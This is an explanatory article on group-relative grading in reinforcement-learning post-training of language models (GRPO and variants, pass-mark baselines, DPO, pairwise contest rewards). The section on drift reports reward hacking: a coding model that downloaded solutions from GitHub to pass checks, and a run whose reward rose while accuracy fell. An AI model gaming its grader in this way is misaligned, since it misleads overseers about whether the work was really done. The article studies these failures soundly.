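# Grading a Model Against Its Own Outputs: What Holds the Absolute Standard in Place

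## What it means to grade a model against its own answers

Developers usually finish training a language model with a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a grader scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many of the algorithms in use since 2024 have the model answer the same prompt several times and credit each answer only for how much it beats the model's other attempts. This relative grading sorts better answers from worse ones, but it can't establish whether the best answer is good or safe. That requires an absolute standard, a level of quality or safety that stays the same whatever the other answers are like. The standard has to come from an anchor outside the training loop, such as an answer key or a written safety rule.

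### One prompt answered four times

Given a school mathematics problem as a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. This distribution is called the policy, and it is what training changes. Sampling means drawing answers from the policy. Four draws will usually give four different texts, which together form a group. If only the first text ends in the correct number, and the grader is an answer key that gives 1 for the correct number and 0 for anything else, the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

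An algorithm could raise each answer's probability in proportion to its reward. This works on average, but it is noisy, especially when every reward is large and positive, because every sampled answer is then pushed up and only the differences in size carry information. So the algorithm first subtracts a baseline from each reward. The group's average reward, here 0.25, can serve as the baseline because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, averaging over several sampled answers estimates the policy's expected reward on that prompt. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes the correct answer, which has an advantage of +0.75, more likely and the wrong ones, which have −0.25, less likely.

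Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known algorithm of this kind, adds a division. For a group of n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. In the example it is 0.5, and the advantages become +1.5 and −0.5. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by n − 1. Dividing by n gives about +1.73 and −0.58, and implementations differ.) The division puts prompts with different reward ranges on one scale: had the answer key paid 100 points in place of 1, the final numbers would be the same. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

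GRPO then gives each token of an answer (a word or a piece of one) the advantage of the whole answer, and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further in the favoured direction once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a set bound. The KL penalty penalizes the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy, which is an earlier copy of the model. Both limits apply regardless of how good the answers are.

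### Origin and present use

GRPO comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm already widely used for language models, that needs fewer computing resources. Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers to each. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH. After training, the majority answer over many samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right had not risen. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had probably moved probability toward correct answers the model could already produce, without adding to its basic abilities.

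GRPO gained wider attention with DeepSeek-R1. Its forerunner R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025, learned through GRPO from rule-based rewards for accuracy and format (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). By September 2026, *CRAFT* (2026) described GRPO as the "de facto choice" for training models to reason. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names five variants, including GSPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and there are others. Developers also freely drop parts of the original method. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics problems, kept the subtraction of the group mean but left out the standard deviation and the reference policy. It omitted the reference policy because two models would not fit in the memory of the two processors used.

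GRPO has lost ground on long tasks. In a coding task that takes hundreds of steps, some attempts finish much sooner than others, and the whole group has to wait for the slowest one. Some environments also allow only one attempt. For these reasons, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, sampled one answer per prompt and took the baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward. Z.ai used the method in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. A smaller model trained with the method scored 29.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 27.0% for a stabilised version of GRPO.

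In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then tried a lighter version, without pretraining the value model, on a 4-billion-parameter model. On single-turn mathematics, GRPO led the single-answer method by 11.1 percentage points at training step 200 and by 1.7 at step 500. When the model could call a Python interpreter, the single-answer method started behind GRPO but finished 1.4 points ahead.

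Switching to a value model changes only how the policy's usual performance is estimated. The value model predicts the reward the current policy will earn, so the advantage still measures an answer against the policy's own usual performance.

### Outside scores, contests and self-judgement

People use "relative" to describe several ways of grading, only some of which can include a standard.

Most commonly, the score comes from outside the model and is centred on the group afterwards. In the example, the answer key graded each text without regard to the other three. According to *F-TIS* (2026), the usual rewards under GRPO are rules that check the format and final answer of a mathematics solution, or whether a program passes all its tests. Such a check is a verifier because it does not depend on a model's judgement. The reward includes the absolute standard, which is removed only when the algorithm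 computes the advantage. Anyone running the training can therefore still use the average reward to see whether the answers are improving by that check.

The outside grader can also be a reward model, a network trained to score answers, typically from people's choices between pairs of them. This provides a weaker outside score. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) point out in *OR ELSE* that a reward model trained this way has no calibrated zero, so they treat its scores as comparative and treat no positive score as a pass. Freezing the reward model keeps its scale fixed but doesn't establish the score at which an answer counts as good.

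A contest reward replaces the outside score with comparisons within a group of answers. A judge (a model that scores or compares answers) picks a winner from each pair, and an answer's reward is the share of its contests that it wins. Four answers make six contests, with each answer taking part in three. The average share of wins is always one half, whether all four answers are excellent or dreadful, so tracking the average reward during training is useless as a check on quality.

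The judge in such contests may be a separate model or the policy itself, acting as a self-judge. In self-rewarding training, the policy's judgements supply the reward, so every update to the policy also updates the grader.

Descriptions of GRPO tend to blur these distinctions. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes it as "a form of rank-based learning", although the rewards in that work come from a fixed set of rules. *APPO* (2026) describes it as optimising performance within the group "rather than absolute scalar values". Both phrases describe the update, not where the reward comes from. Even for the update, "rank-based" is not quite right, because the formula uses distances from the mean. A group with rewards 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has the same ranking as one with rewards 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the runner-up's advantage is about −0.24 in the first group and +0.39 in the second.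 The advantages therefore keep some information from the outside score that a ranking alone would lose.

School examiners distinguish norm-referenced grading, which ranks candidates against others who took the same test, from criterion-referenced grading, which compares each candidate's work with a stated description of what must be achieved. GRPO with an answer key combines a criterion-referenced reward with a norm-referenced advantage. With a contest reward, both the reward and the advantage are norm-referenced.

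### Why developers grade this way

Relative grading removes most of the effect of prompt difficulty. Bai and colleagues write each reward as the group mean plus a remainder. The mean is the same for every answer in the group and reflects only how easy the prompt is, so subtracting it leaves the part that separates one answer from another. Suppose the policy later gets three out of four right on the problem from the example. Each correct answer now earns +0.5 and the wrong one −1.5, the mirror image of the earlier numbers, so an unexpected failure counts for much more than an expected success.

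The cancellation is imperfect, though. Yang and colleagues looked only at groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, since the others have no effect on training. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, any group of four that affects training still contains at least one correct answer, so its average is at least 0.25, above the true rate of 0.1. A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of at most 0.75 before the division, instead of the 0.9 it would get with the true rate as the baseline. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, correct answers get too little weight on every problem the policy solves less than half the time, and wrong answers to easier problems get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. Larger groups reduce it but take more compute to sample. Across all groups, including those with no effect on training,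 the baseline is correct on average, so the bias distorts how much different prompts count but is not evidence that the comparison itself pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

The original motive was to save computing resources. PPO needs a value model, usually about as large as the policy, which Hou and colleagues say essentially doubles training memory. A value model is also hard to train, because it has to make good predictions at every token while the reward typically arrives only at the last. When Bai and colleagues measured an untrained value model at step ten, as policy updates began, its explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on tool use, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A group average needs no training, so it can be used from the first step.

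Another argument is that comparing is often easier than scoring. Scoring an essay out of 10 requires a scale that stays the same from one essay to the next, whereas choosing the better of two requires only the two essays. Shao and colleagues make a similar point when they say that GRPO suits reward models, which typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. This is a plausible reason to trust a judge's rankings but not its absolute scores, since a judge could rank two answers correctly even if both were unsafe.

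### How a standard drifts

Drift is a gradual change in the quality that a given grade or reward stands for. It can begin with the comparison group. The correct answer in the example had an advantage of +1.5 when the rest of its group was wrong, but the same text gets only +0.5 once the policy gets three out of four right. If the policy gets worse, a mediocre answer starts to get the advantage that only a good one used to get. An answer key still gives the correct number a reward of 1, so only the advantage drifts, but under a contest reward, the reward drifts too.

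The grader can change too, sometimes by design. Shao and colleagues expected that an old reward model might no longer be able to supervise an improved policy. In an iterative variant of GRPO, they therefore kept training the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of older data, and reset the reference policy to the current one. Two rounds of this raised accuracy, the first more than the second. But a score of 0.8 from the retrained reward model may not indicate the same quality as before, and the KL penalty now measures distance from a later policy. In their experiments, the reward model's training data was based on a rule that checked whether answers were correct, so the retraining still depended on a check outside the loop, which a model judging its own answers lacks unless someone adds one.

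The model can also learn to exploit a grader that stays the same. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, disclosed a case from training GLM-5.2 on coding tasks with a pass/fail reward. The model began downloading code from GitHub, and did so more often than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. A pass no longer meant that the model had written the solution itself. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Subtracting the group average doesn't prevent this. An answer that exploits the grader gets a higher reward than the honest failures in its group, so its advantage is positive and training makes it more likely. As the exploit spreads through the group, the average rises, and honest attempts that fail the check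 are penalized more heavily.

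## What subtracting the group average keeps and loses

Suppose a grader marks answers from 0 to 10, with 5 as the pass mark. The policy's four answers score 9, 8, 8 and 7 on one prompt, and 3, 2, 2 and 1 on another. The group averages are 8 and 2, and subtracting them leaves advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1 in both cases. Training therefore reinforces the answer that scored 3, which failed, as strongly as the one that scored 9. It also discourages the answer that scored 7, even though it passed.

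Subtracting the group average keeps the differences between answers but discards their common level, so the result can't show whether any answer meets a pass mark. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences. Both groups then have advantages of about +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22, as do groups scoring 10, 5, 5 and 0 or 2.01, 2, 2 and 1.99. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) analyzes the limiting case of a very large group and a prompt with only two possible answers. The advantage there depends on how often the policy gives each answer and which answer has the higher reward, but not on how much higher that reward is.

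When every answer in a group is wrong, training will still almost always make at least one of them more likely. Deviations from the group average sum to zero, so unless all the rewards are equal, at least one is above the average. Swapnil, Saha and colleagues (2025) call this error reinforcement in *GRPO++*. They encountered it while training small models to recognise skin diseases from photographs with only three answers per image, where all three are often wrong.

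### Groups with equal rewards

A group with equal rewards contributes nothing to the gradient, whether its four answers all score 2 or all score 9. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a standard deviation of zero.) This wastes little besides computing time when every answer is good, but when every answer is bad, the update does nothing to discourage them.

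Groups in which every answer gets the same reward produce no gradient, and they are common with pass/fail rewards. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, and the G answers in a group are independent, all the rewards agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using existing records of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They found that 59% of the problems would produce no gradient in groups of four, 44% in groups of eight, and 17% even in groups of 64. No group size helps with the 4.0% of problems that the model never solved or the 7.2% that it solved every time.

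The share of groups with equal rewards can also grow as training succeeds, because the policy comes to solve more prompts on every attempt. DAPO, a GRPO variant, discards these groups and samples replacements. This prevents empty updates but requires generating more answers, and the policy still learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer failed.

### Why the average update still points toward higher reward

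All of this concerns single groups, but training adds up the updates from many groups. There is a good algebraic reply to the two-group example.

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, and r(y) for that answer's reward. For each sampled answer, the update multiplies the advantage by ∇log π(y), the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make y more likely. The probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one, so the policy can't make every answer more likely at once, and ∇log π(y) averages to zero over answers drawn from the policy. So if the algorithm subtracts a baseline b from an answer's reward, and b does not depend on that answer, the baseline contributes b times zero to the expected update. Han and Hu (2026) prove this in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, including the case where a slightly different copy of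 the model wrote the answers.

The group average does depend on the answer, because the answer is one of the numbers averaged. The repair is simple:

rᵢ − mean of the group = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − mean of the other answers)

In the failing group, the other three answers average 1⅔. The 3 beats them by 1⅓, and three quarters of that is the +1 from the example. Since the other answers are independent of this one, their mean is a legitimate baseline, and so

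expected update = (G − 1)/G × ∇(expected reward)

*Dr. Kernel* (2026) traces the shrinkage to this self-inclusion, and *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for pass/fail rewards. The factor is 3/4 for groups of four and 7/8 for groups of eight. It is the same for every prompt, so a slightly larger learning rate cancels it.

Suppose the failing prompt has only four possible texts, which score 9, 3, 2 and 1, and the policy produces them with probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.25. The expected reward is 2.35. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each text, the expected push on each would be its probability times its reward minus 2.35, before the factor of 3/4. That gives +0.33 for the 9, +0.16 for the 3, −0.16 for the 2 and −0.34 for the 1. About four groups in five contain no 9, and in many of those the 3 is the highest score. Even so, the 9 receives twice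 the push of the 3 on average, though it is one-fifth as likely. Once the expected reward passes 3, the push on the 3 becomes negative.

Using the pass mark of 5 as the baseline would give the same four numbers. Every sampled 3 would have an advantage of −2, but every sampled 2 would have −3 and every sampled 1 would have −4. When the 2 and the 1 lose probability, some of it goes to the 3 in groups where the 3 does not appear. In expectation, subtracting 5 and subtracting the group average therefore differ only by the constant factor.

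So when the reward comes from outside the model and stays fixed, subtracting the group average preserves the absolute standard, because training still increases the policy's expected reward. A developer who considers a 3 no better than a 2 because both fail is objecting to the 0 to 10 scale. With a pass/fail reward, all four outputs in the failing group would score zero and produce no update.

The argument establishes only the direction in which the policy moves. If the policy never samples the response that scores 9, it will climb to the one that scores 3 and stay there, and the advantages will not show that the prompt remains unsolved. The argument also doesn't help with a win-rate reward, because its average is one half at any level of quality.

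### What finite groups and the division change

A sampled average is a noisy baseline. In groups of 4 to 16, the usual size, it often falls well above or below the policy's true average on the prompt, and every advantage in the group shifts with it. This noise cancels over many groups, but each training run contains a limited number of them.

It is still somewhat unclear how much the noise matters. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that, for large groups, the error in GRPO's gradient is no larger than with any baseline that depends only on the prompt. But Han and Hu show that the average reward is the baseline that gives the least noisy gradient only if reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of ∇log π(y). Longer answers tend to have larger gradients, and length tends to correlate with reward, so they expect the average to be far from optimal in some cases.

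The main theorem of Yang and colleagues covers only mixed groups, those with at least one right and one wrong answer. It assumes pass/fail rewards, independent answers, and subtraction of the group average without division. The bias is zero when the policy solves a prompt exactly half the time. When the success rate is below one in eight, every mixed group of two to eight answers underestimates the advantages. A companion theorem extends the result to graded rewards between 0 and 1, but it establishes the direction of the error only for very hard and very easy prompts.

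Subtracting the group average scales a correct answer's expected advantage by (G − 1)/G on every prompt, which is three quarters for groups of four. Counting only mixed groups can change this average a good deal. On the earlier prompt, which the policy solves one time in ten, the change is tiny: a correct answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.676, almost exactly three quarters of the true value of 0.9. At a success rate of nine in ten, the mixed-group average is 0.28, against a true value of 0.1. Most groups containing a correct answer are then all correct and give it zero advantage, and including them lowers the average to 0.075, again three quarters of the true value.

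Yang and colleagues also tested a correction. It keeps a running estimate of the policy's overall accuracy, then gives more weight to right answers on prompts where the policy scores below that estimate and to wrong answers on prompts where it scores above it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 gave between 47.8% and 48.1%. These gains are evidence that reweighting helps, but the correction would change how much each prompt counts even if the original weights were unbiased.

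Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. For pass/fail rewards and large groups, Bay and Yearick show that GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives the same function and notes that it always rises with p, so the policy is still rewarded for solving any single prompt more often. But the division changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. A small gain in success rate has a weight of 2 on a prompt solved half the time and about 4.6 on one solved 5% or 95% of the time. Because all prompts share one set of parameters, this can alter which skills the model learns. When Bay and Yearick weight the mathematics problems by this rule, the division raises the share of the gradient from the easiest and hardest problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. For groups of eight, the rise is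 much smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0% in their simulated run, because equal-reward groups are most frequent on those problems.

On a graded scale, the division causes another problem. When a rare 9 appears in a group with scores of 2, 2 and 1, its advantage is +5.5 before the division and +1.49 after it. The 3 in the failing group had an advantage of +1 before and +1.22 after. An excellent answer and a bad answer that is slightly better than the rest of its group are therefore reinforced almost equally, and the results for pass/fail rewards don't guarantee anything about what a policy learns from that.

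Clipping is another exception. The algorithm often trains on answers from a slightly older copy of the policy, or from separate software that computes the token probabilities a little differently. To correct for this, it weights each token by the probability ratio, which clipping limits. Han and Hu prove that with this limit, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update. Subtracting 5 instead of the group average can therefore change the expected update as well as the noise.

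### Putting the pass mark into the baseline

The most direct way to restore the pass mark is to keep the baseline from falling below it. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets the baseline to the pass mark or the group average, whichever is higher, so a failing answer can never have a positive advantage. When the average is above the pass mark, the method is the same as GRPO without the division, and good answers are still compared with one another.

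A simpler rule, the "Sign" advantage, ignores the group and assigns +1 to a pass and −1 to a fail. The table applies both rules to the two groups from the example and to a mixed group.

| Rule | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 6, 4, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | +1, 0, 0, −1 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | +3, +1, −2, −2 |
| CoRPO, pass mark 5 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | −2, −3, −3, −4 | +1, −1, −4, −4 |
| Sign, pass mark 5 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | +1, −1, −1, −1 |

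The mixed group shows that treating all-failing groups as a special case is not enough. In GRPO++, Swapnil and colleagues penalize every answer when none passes, with larger penalties for answers that were more probable under the policy. As soon as one answer passes, the method reverts to ordinary GRPO, which pushes up the 4 in the mixed group again.

Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to check solutions. The model saw a question with two candidate solutions, one right and one wrong, and rated each from −2 (surely wrong) to 2 (surely right). Its reward was 1 or 0.5 for rating the right solution higher, depending on the margin, and −1 or −2 otherwise. The pass mark was 0. In one case the model rated the right solution −1 and the wrong one +1, for a reward of −1. The group average was −1.125, so GRPO gave this error an advantage of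 +0.125, while CoRPO gave it −1. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the answers were failures with a positive advantage.

Accuracy differed only modestly, and each method led on some tests. After training on coding problems, GRPO scored higher on coding (67.1% to 65.5%, averaged over 16 attempts per problem), while CoRPO scored higher on mathematics (61.7% to 60.2%). After training on mathematics, GRPO scored higher on mathematics (63.0% to 61.5%) and CoRPO scored higher on coding (47.2% to 47.0%). Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO generalises better. The results from the coding-trained model give that some support, but the 0.2-point lead after mathematics training is very weak evidence.

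GRPO did better than CoRPO on both of the tasks they were trained on, which is evidence that subtracting the group average doesn't set the wrong objective. The algebra supports this too. For fresh answers, without clipping or division, the expected update increases the average of m − b/G, where m is the group's average reward, b is a baseline shared by the whole group, and G is the group size. GRPO's baseline is m, so raising the group's average always counts for (G − 1)/G of its full value. With CoRPO's baseline, it counts fully below the pass mark and for (G − 1)/G above it. In groups of eight, the difference is one-eighth, so the two methods have almost the same objective, and both still favor an answer scored 3 over one scored 2.

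The course of training does differ. Early on, only about 30% of CoRPO's answers had the group average as their baseline, and its updates mostly made failed answers less likely. GRPO's updates raised and lowered the probability of answers about equally throughout. The share of hard coding problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts fell from 87.0% to 81.7% between the middle and the end of GRPO training, but rose from 75.6% to 80.9% with CoRPO. Garg and colleagues attribute the pattern to more cautious updates, which is plausible. But a baseline far above the policy's actual average also makes the gradient noisier, as Han and Hu's variance formulas imply.

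Someone still has to choose the pass mark. This was easy in this experiment because an outside record showed which solution was right. Garg and colleagues call the choice inherently open in general, since the method is meant for poorly calibrated rewards.

### A fixed threshold for pass/fail rewards

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, report far larger effects from the Sign advantage. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K for 200 steps, with four answers per prompt and seven random seeds. The comparison method, which subtracted the group average and divided by the standard deviation, raised accuracy from 25.5% to 28.4%, while Sign raised it to 73.8%. In a logged run of the comparison method, 69% of the 800 groups produced no gradient because all four answers earned the same reward. All four were wrong in 55% of the groups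 and right in 14.5%.

Sign gets an update from each of those groups. When all the answers are wrong, it lowers the probability of them all, and Nie and colleagues prove that this raises, on average, the chance that at least one of the next G answers is right. The proof uses the earlier fact that probability taken from wrong answers must go to other answers, some of which are right.

A gap of 45 points does not prove that the group average is the wrong baseline. Sign subtracts a constant baseline of one half from the reward and doubles the result, so its expected update on each prompt has the same direction as that of plain group-average subtraction. Nie and colleagues calculate that at a success rate of one in four, Sign's expected update is 2.0 times the gradient of the success rate, against 1.425 times for the comparison method. A third rule, which gives equal-reward groups a quarter of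 Sign's strength, has a multiplier of 1.016 but reached 45.9%. Expected strength does not explain the order of the results, which fits the number of groups that produce any update much better.

Doubling the group size from four to eight answers per prompt is an even clearer test. The comparison method rose from 28.4% to 81.7%, and Sign reached 85.8%. The larger groups ran with a shorter limit on answer length and other changes in settings, so the two group sizes are not perfectly comparable. Still, adding samples makes equal-reward groups rarer and could not have fixed a wrong objective, so most of the original gap came from too little usable signal in a short run.

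There are reasons to discount even the remaining gap. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, the models trained with groups of eight scored 29.3% with Sign and 32.3% with the comparison method, over three seeds each, and Sign's individual results ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%. A weaker 2-billion-parameter model gained nothing from Sign, staying at 17.4%. The baseline score of 25.5% is also peculiar, because the same untrained model was right 81.4% of the time on a single attempt at 200 of the GSM8K questions, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer. In that test, one checkpoint of the comparison method scored 85.3% and one of Sign scored 93.2%. Much of the headline gain may therefore have come from learning to answer in the form or length the main test required, rather than from learning mathematics.

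Pushing down whole groups also carries a risk that the proofs about averages don't cover. Right and wrong answers to a problem often share most of their steps, so making the wrong ones less likely can make the right ones less likely too. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time and found that some correct answers became barely more likely and others became less likely. The correct answers that improved least tended to be in groups where the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Removing all the downward pushes usually raised the likelihood of correct answers more, but it also lowered benchmark accuracy by 1.3 points on one model, so the pushes do some good. The study left out groups in which every answer was wrong.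 The risk may well be greater there, because those groups have no correct answer to make the shared steps more likely again.

### Rewards learned from comparisons have no pass mark

Both fixes assume that a score of 5, or a verdict of "pass", means the same thing on every prompt. That can be true with an answer key or a test suite, but it can't be with a reward model trained on people's choices between answers, because of the model's training objective.

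Such a model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score on a prompt changes none of them. Scores of 9, 8, 8 and 7 and scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 both predict that people will choose the best answer over the second best 73% of the time. No number of comparisons, however accurate, can distinguish the two sets. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 4 might belong to an excellent answer on one prompt and a useless answer on another. A trained network will have some constant for each prompt, which depends on its starting weights and whatever it generalises from other prompts, but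 the comparisons don't determine it.

For these rewards, subtracting the group average removes only an arbitrary constant and keeps the differences between scores, which are all that the comparisons established. Garg and colleagues similarly call the group-relative method a good match for preference-based reward models and a poor one for rewards meant to measure correctness. The expected-reward argument still holds for a frozen reward model, but no level of that reward marks where an answer becomes acceptable. Applying CoRPO to such scores with a pass mark of zero would therefore treat an arbitrary threshold as a standard. Someone would have to provide another kind of judgement to place the threshold properly, such as marking which answers are acceptable.

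Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) inherits the problem. It dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the policy itself on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The policy's own probabilities imply a reward for answer y to prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, β sets how strongly training holds the policy near it, and Z(x) is a quantity that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the Z(x) terms of the two answers cancel. This helps because nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, but it also means that the training data again don't determine the reward's absolute level. If we drop the Z(x) term and use the rest as a score, an answer scores zero when it is exactly as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy, so both terrible and excellent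 answers can score zero.

The objective can improve even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth, the ratio of preferred to rejected rises fourfold, so the loss falls. Deng and colleagues cite several studies that observed such declines in the preferred answer's probability during DPO training, and they tested for the same effect in GRPO.

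## Rewards made from contests between a model's own answers

Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, so some developers skip the score and use a contest reward, which is the share of contests an answer wins against the model's other answers in its group. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses this reward. Its judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, which compares the answers on written criteria introduced one after another during training.

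### Why the average reward stays at one half

Every contest has one winner. If each of G answers meets every other, the group plays G(G − 1)/2 contests and shares out that many wins. Each answer plays G − 1 contests, so the average share of wins is

[G(G − 1)/2] / [G(G − 1)] = 1/2

The same holds for the policy as a whole. If two answers, a and b, are drawn independently from one policy, their labels are interchangeable, so a is as likely to beat b as b is to beat a. The two probabilities sum to one, so each is one half, however good the answers are and however well the judge chooses. Freezing the judge doesn't change this, because the opponents still get better or worse along with the policy.

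On the failing prompt from the previous section, the policy produces texts worth 9, 3, 2 and 1 with probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.25. If a tie counts as half a win, the four texts win 97.5%, 82.5%, 47.5% and 12.5% of their contests against a random draw from the policy, and the weighted average is exactly 50%. If training then moves the policy to the 9 in 80% of cases and the 3 in the other 20%, the average score rises from 2.35 to 7.8, but the average win rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is still 50%. A policy that had decayed until it wrote only the text worth 1 would also average 50%.

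In some versions of the reward, the average can change, but for reasons unrelated to quality. If both sides score zero in a tie, the average rises when the judge declares fewer ties. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) pair the answers at random, ask the judge twice with the order swapped, and drop any pair on which the verdicts conflict. The loser receives a fixed penalty, and the winner receives a bonus that shrinks as its length increases relative to the shortest winner in the group, so the average reward rises when the winners become more similar in length.

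The policy can still be changing when the curve is flat. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that the expected update is the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. Each update pushes that win rate above one half, and the next round of sampling resets it by bringing in new opponents. If the judge always prefers the answer with the higher underlying reward, the best answer the policy can produce keeps gaining probability until the policy no longer produces worse ones.

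But contests discard the size of each win. In the example, the push on a text is its probability times the amount by which its win rate exceeds one half, which gives +0.024 for the text scored 9 and +0.081 for the text scored 3. With the outside scores, the 9 received twice the push of the 3. With contests, the 3 receives more than three times the push of the 9, because a win by seven points counts no more than a win by one. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* also shows that when quality is random, the answer that wins most contests can have the lower average reward. For instance, an approach that scores 8 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise beats a steady 7.5 in 90% of contests, though its average is 7.2.

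Training can use only rankings in the update and still track progress. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) takes scores from a separate reward model and keeps only their order, giving the best answer an advantage of +2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. The update loses how far apart the scores were here too, but the reward model's average score remains available, and Choi and colleagues plot it to compare their runs with GRPO.

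### The case for contests

The main argument for contests is that judges are often bad at scoring answers separately. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that as a policy improves, the judge's scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. In one group, repeated scores of the same answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is small when they bunch together, it turns the judge's random errors into full-sized advantages.

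Contests only partly avoid this. When two answers are almost equally good, the verdict is nearly random, but the rewards are spread just as widely. In a group of four with a consistent ranking, the win shares are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and the advantages are +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, however much or little the answers differ. Cao and colleagues' rule of dropping inconsistent pairs is a sensible response.

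Judging every pair also takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues compared designs that need less. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on travel planning with groups of eight, then measured how often judges preferred its plans to those of strong closed models. Before this training, judges preferred its plans 16.4% of the time.

| Design | Contests per group of eight | Win rate after training |
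|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |
| Knockout with seeding | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system (equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| One pivot answer | 7 | 27.8% |

The pivot is the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Every other answer is compared only with the pivot, so two answers that both beat it are hard to tell apart. The seeded knockout uses the results of these comparisons to arrange the draw, which keeps the best answers from eliminating each other early. Zhang and colleagues call the pivot a "quality anchor", but it changes whenever the policy does. The average win rate against the pivot needn't be one half, but it measures only how the policy's random samples compare with another of its own answers.

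### How much contests gain over separate scores

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues report a win rate on travel planning of 41.8% with the seeded knockout and 16.4% with GRPO using separate scores. Some of the gain may come from extra information, because the contest judge read the model's reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, while the judge for GRPO saw only the answer.

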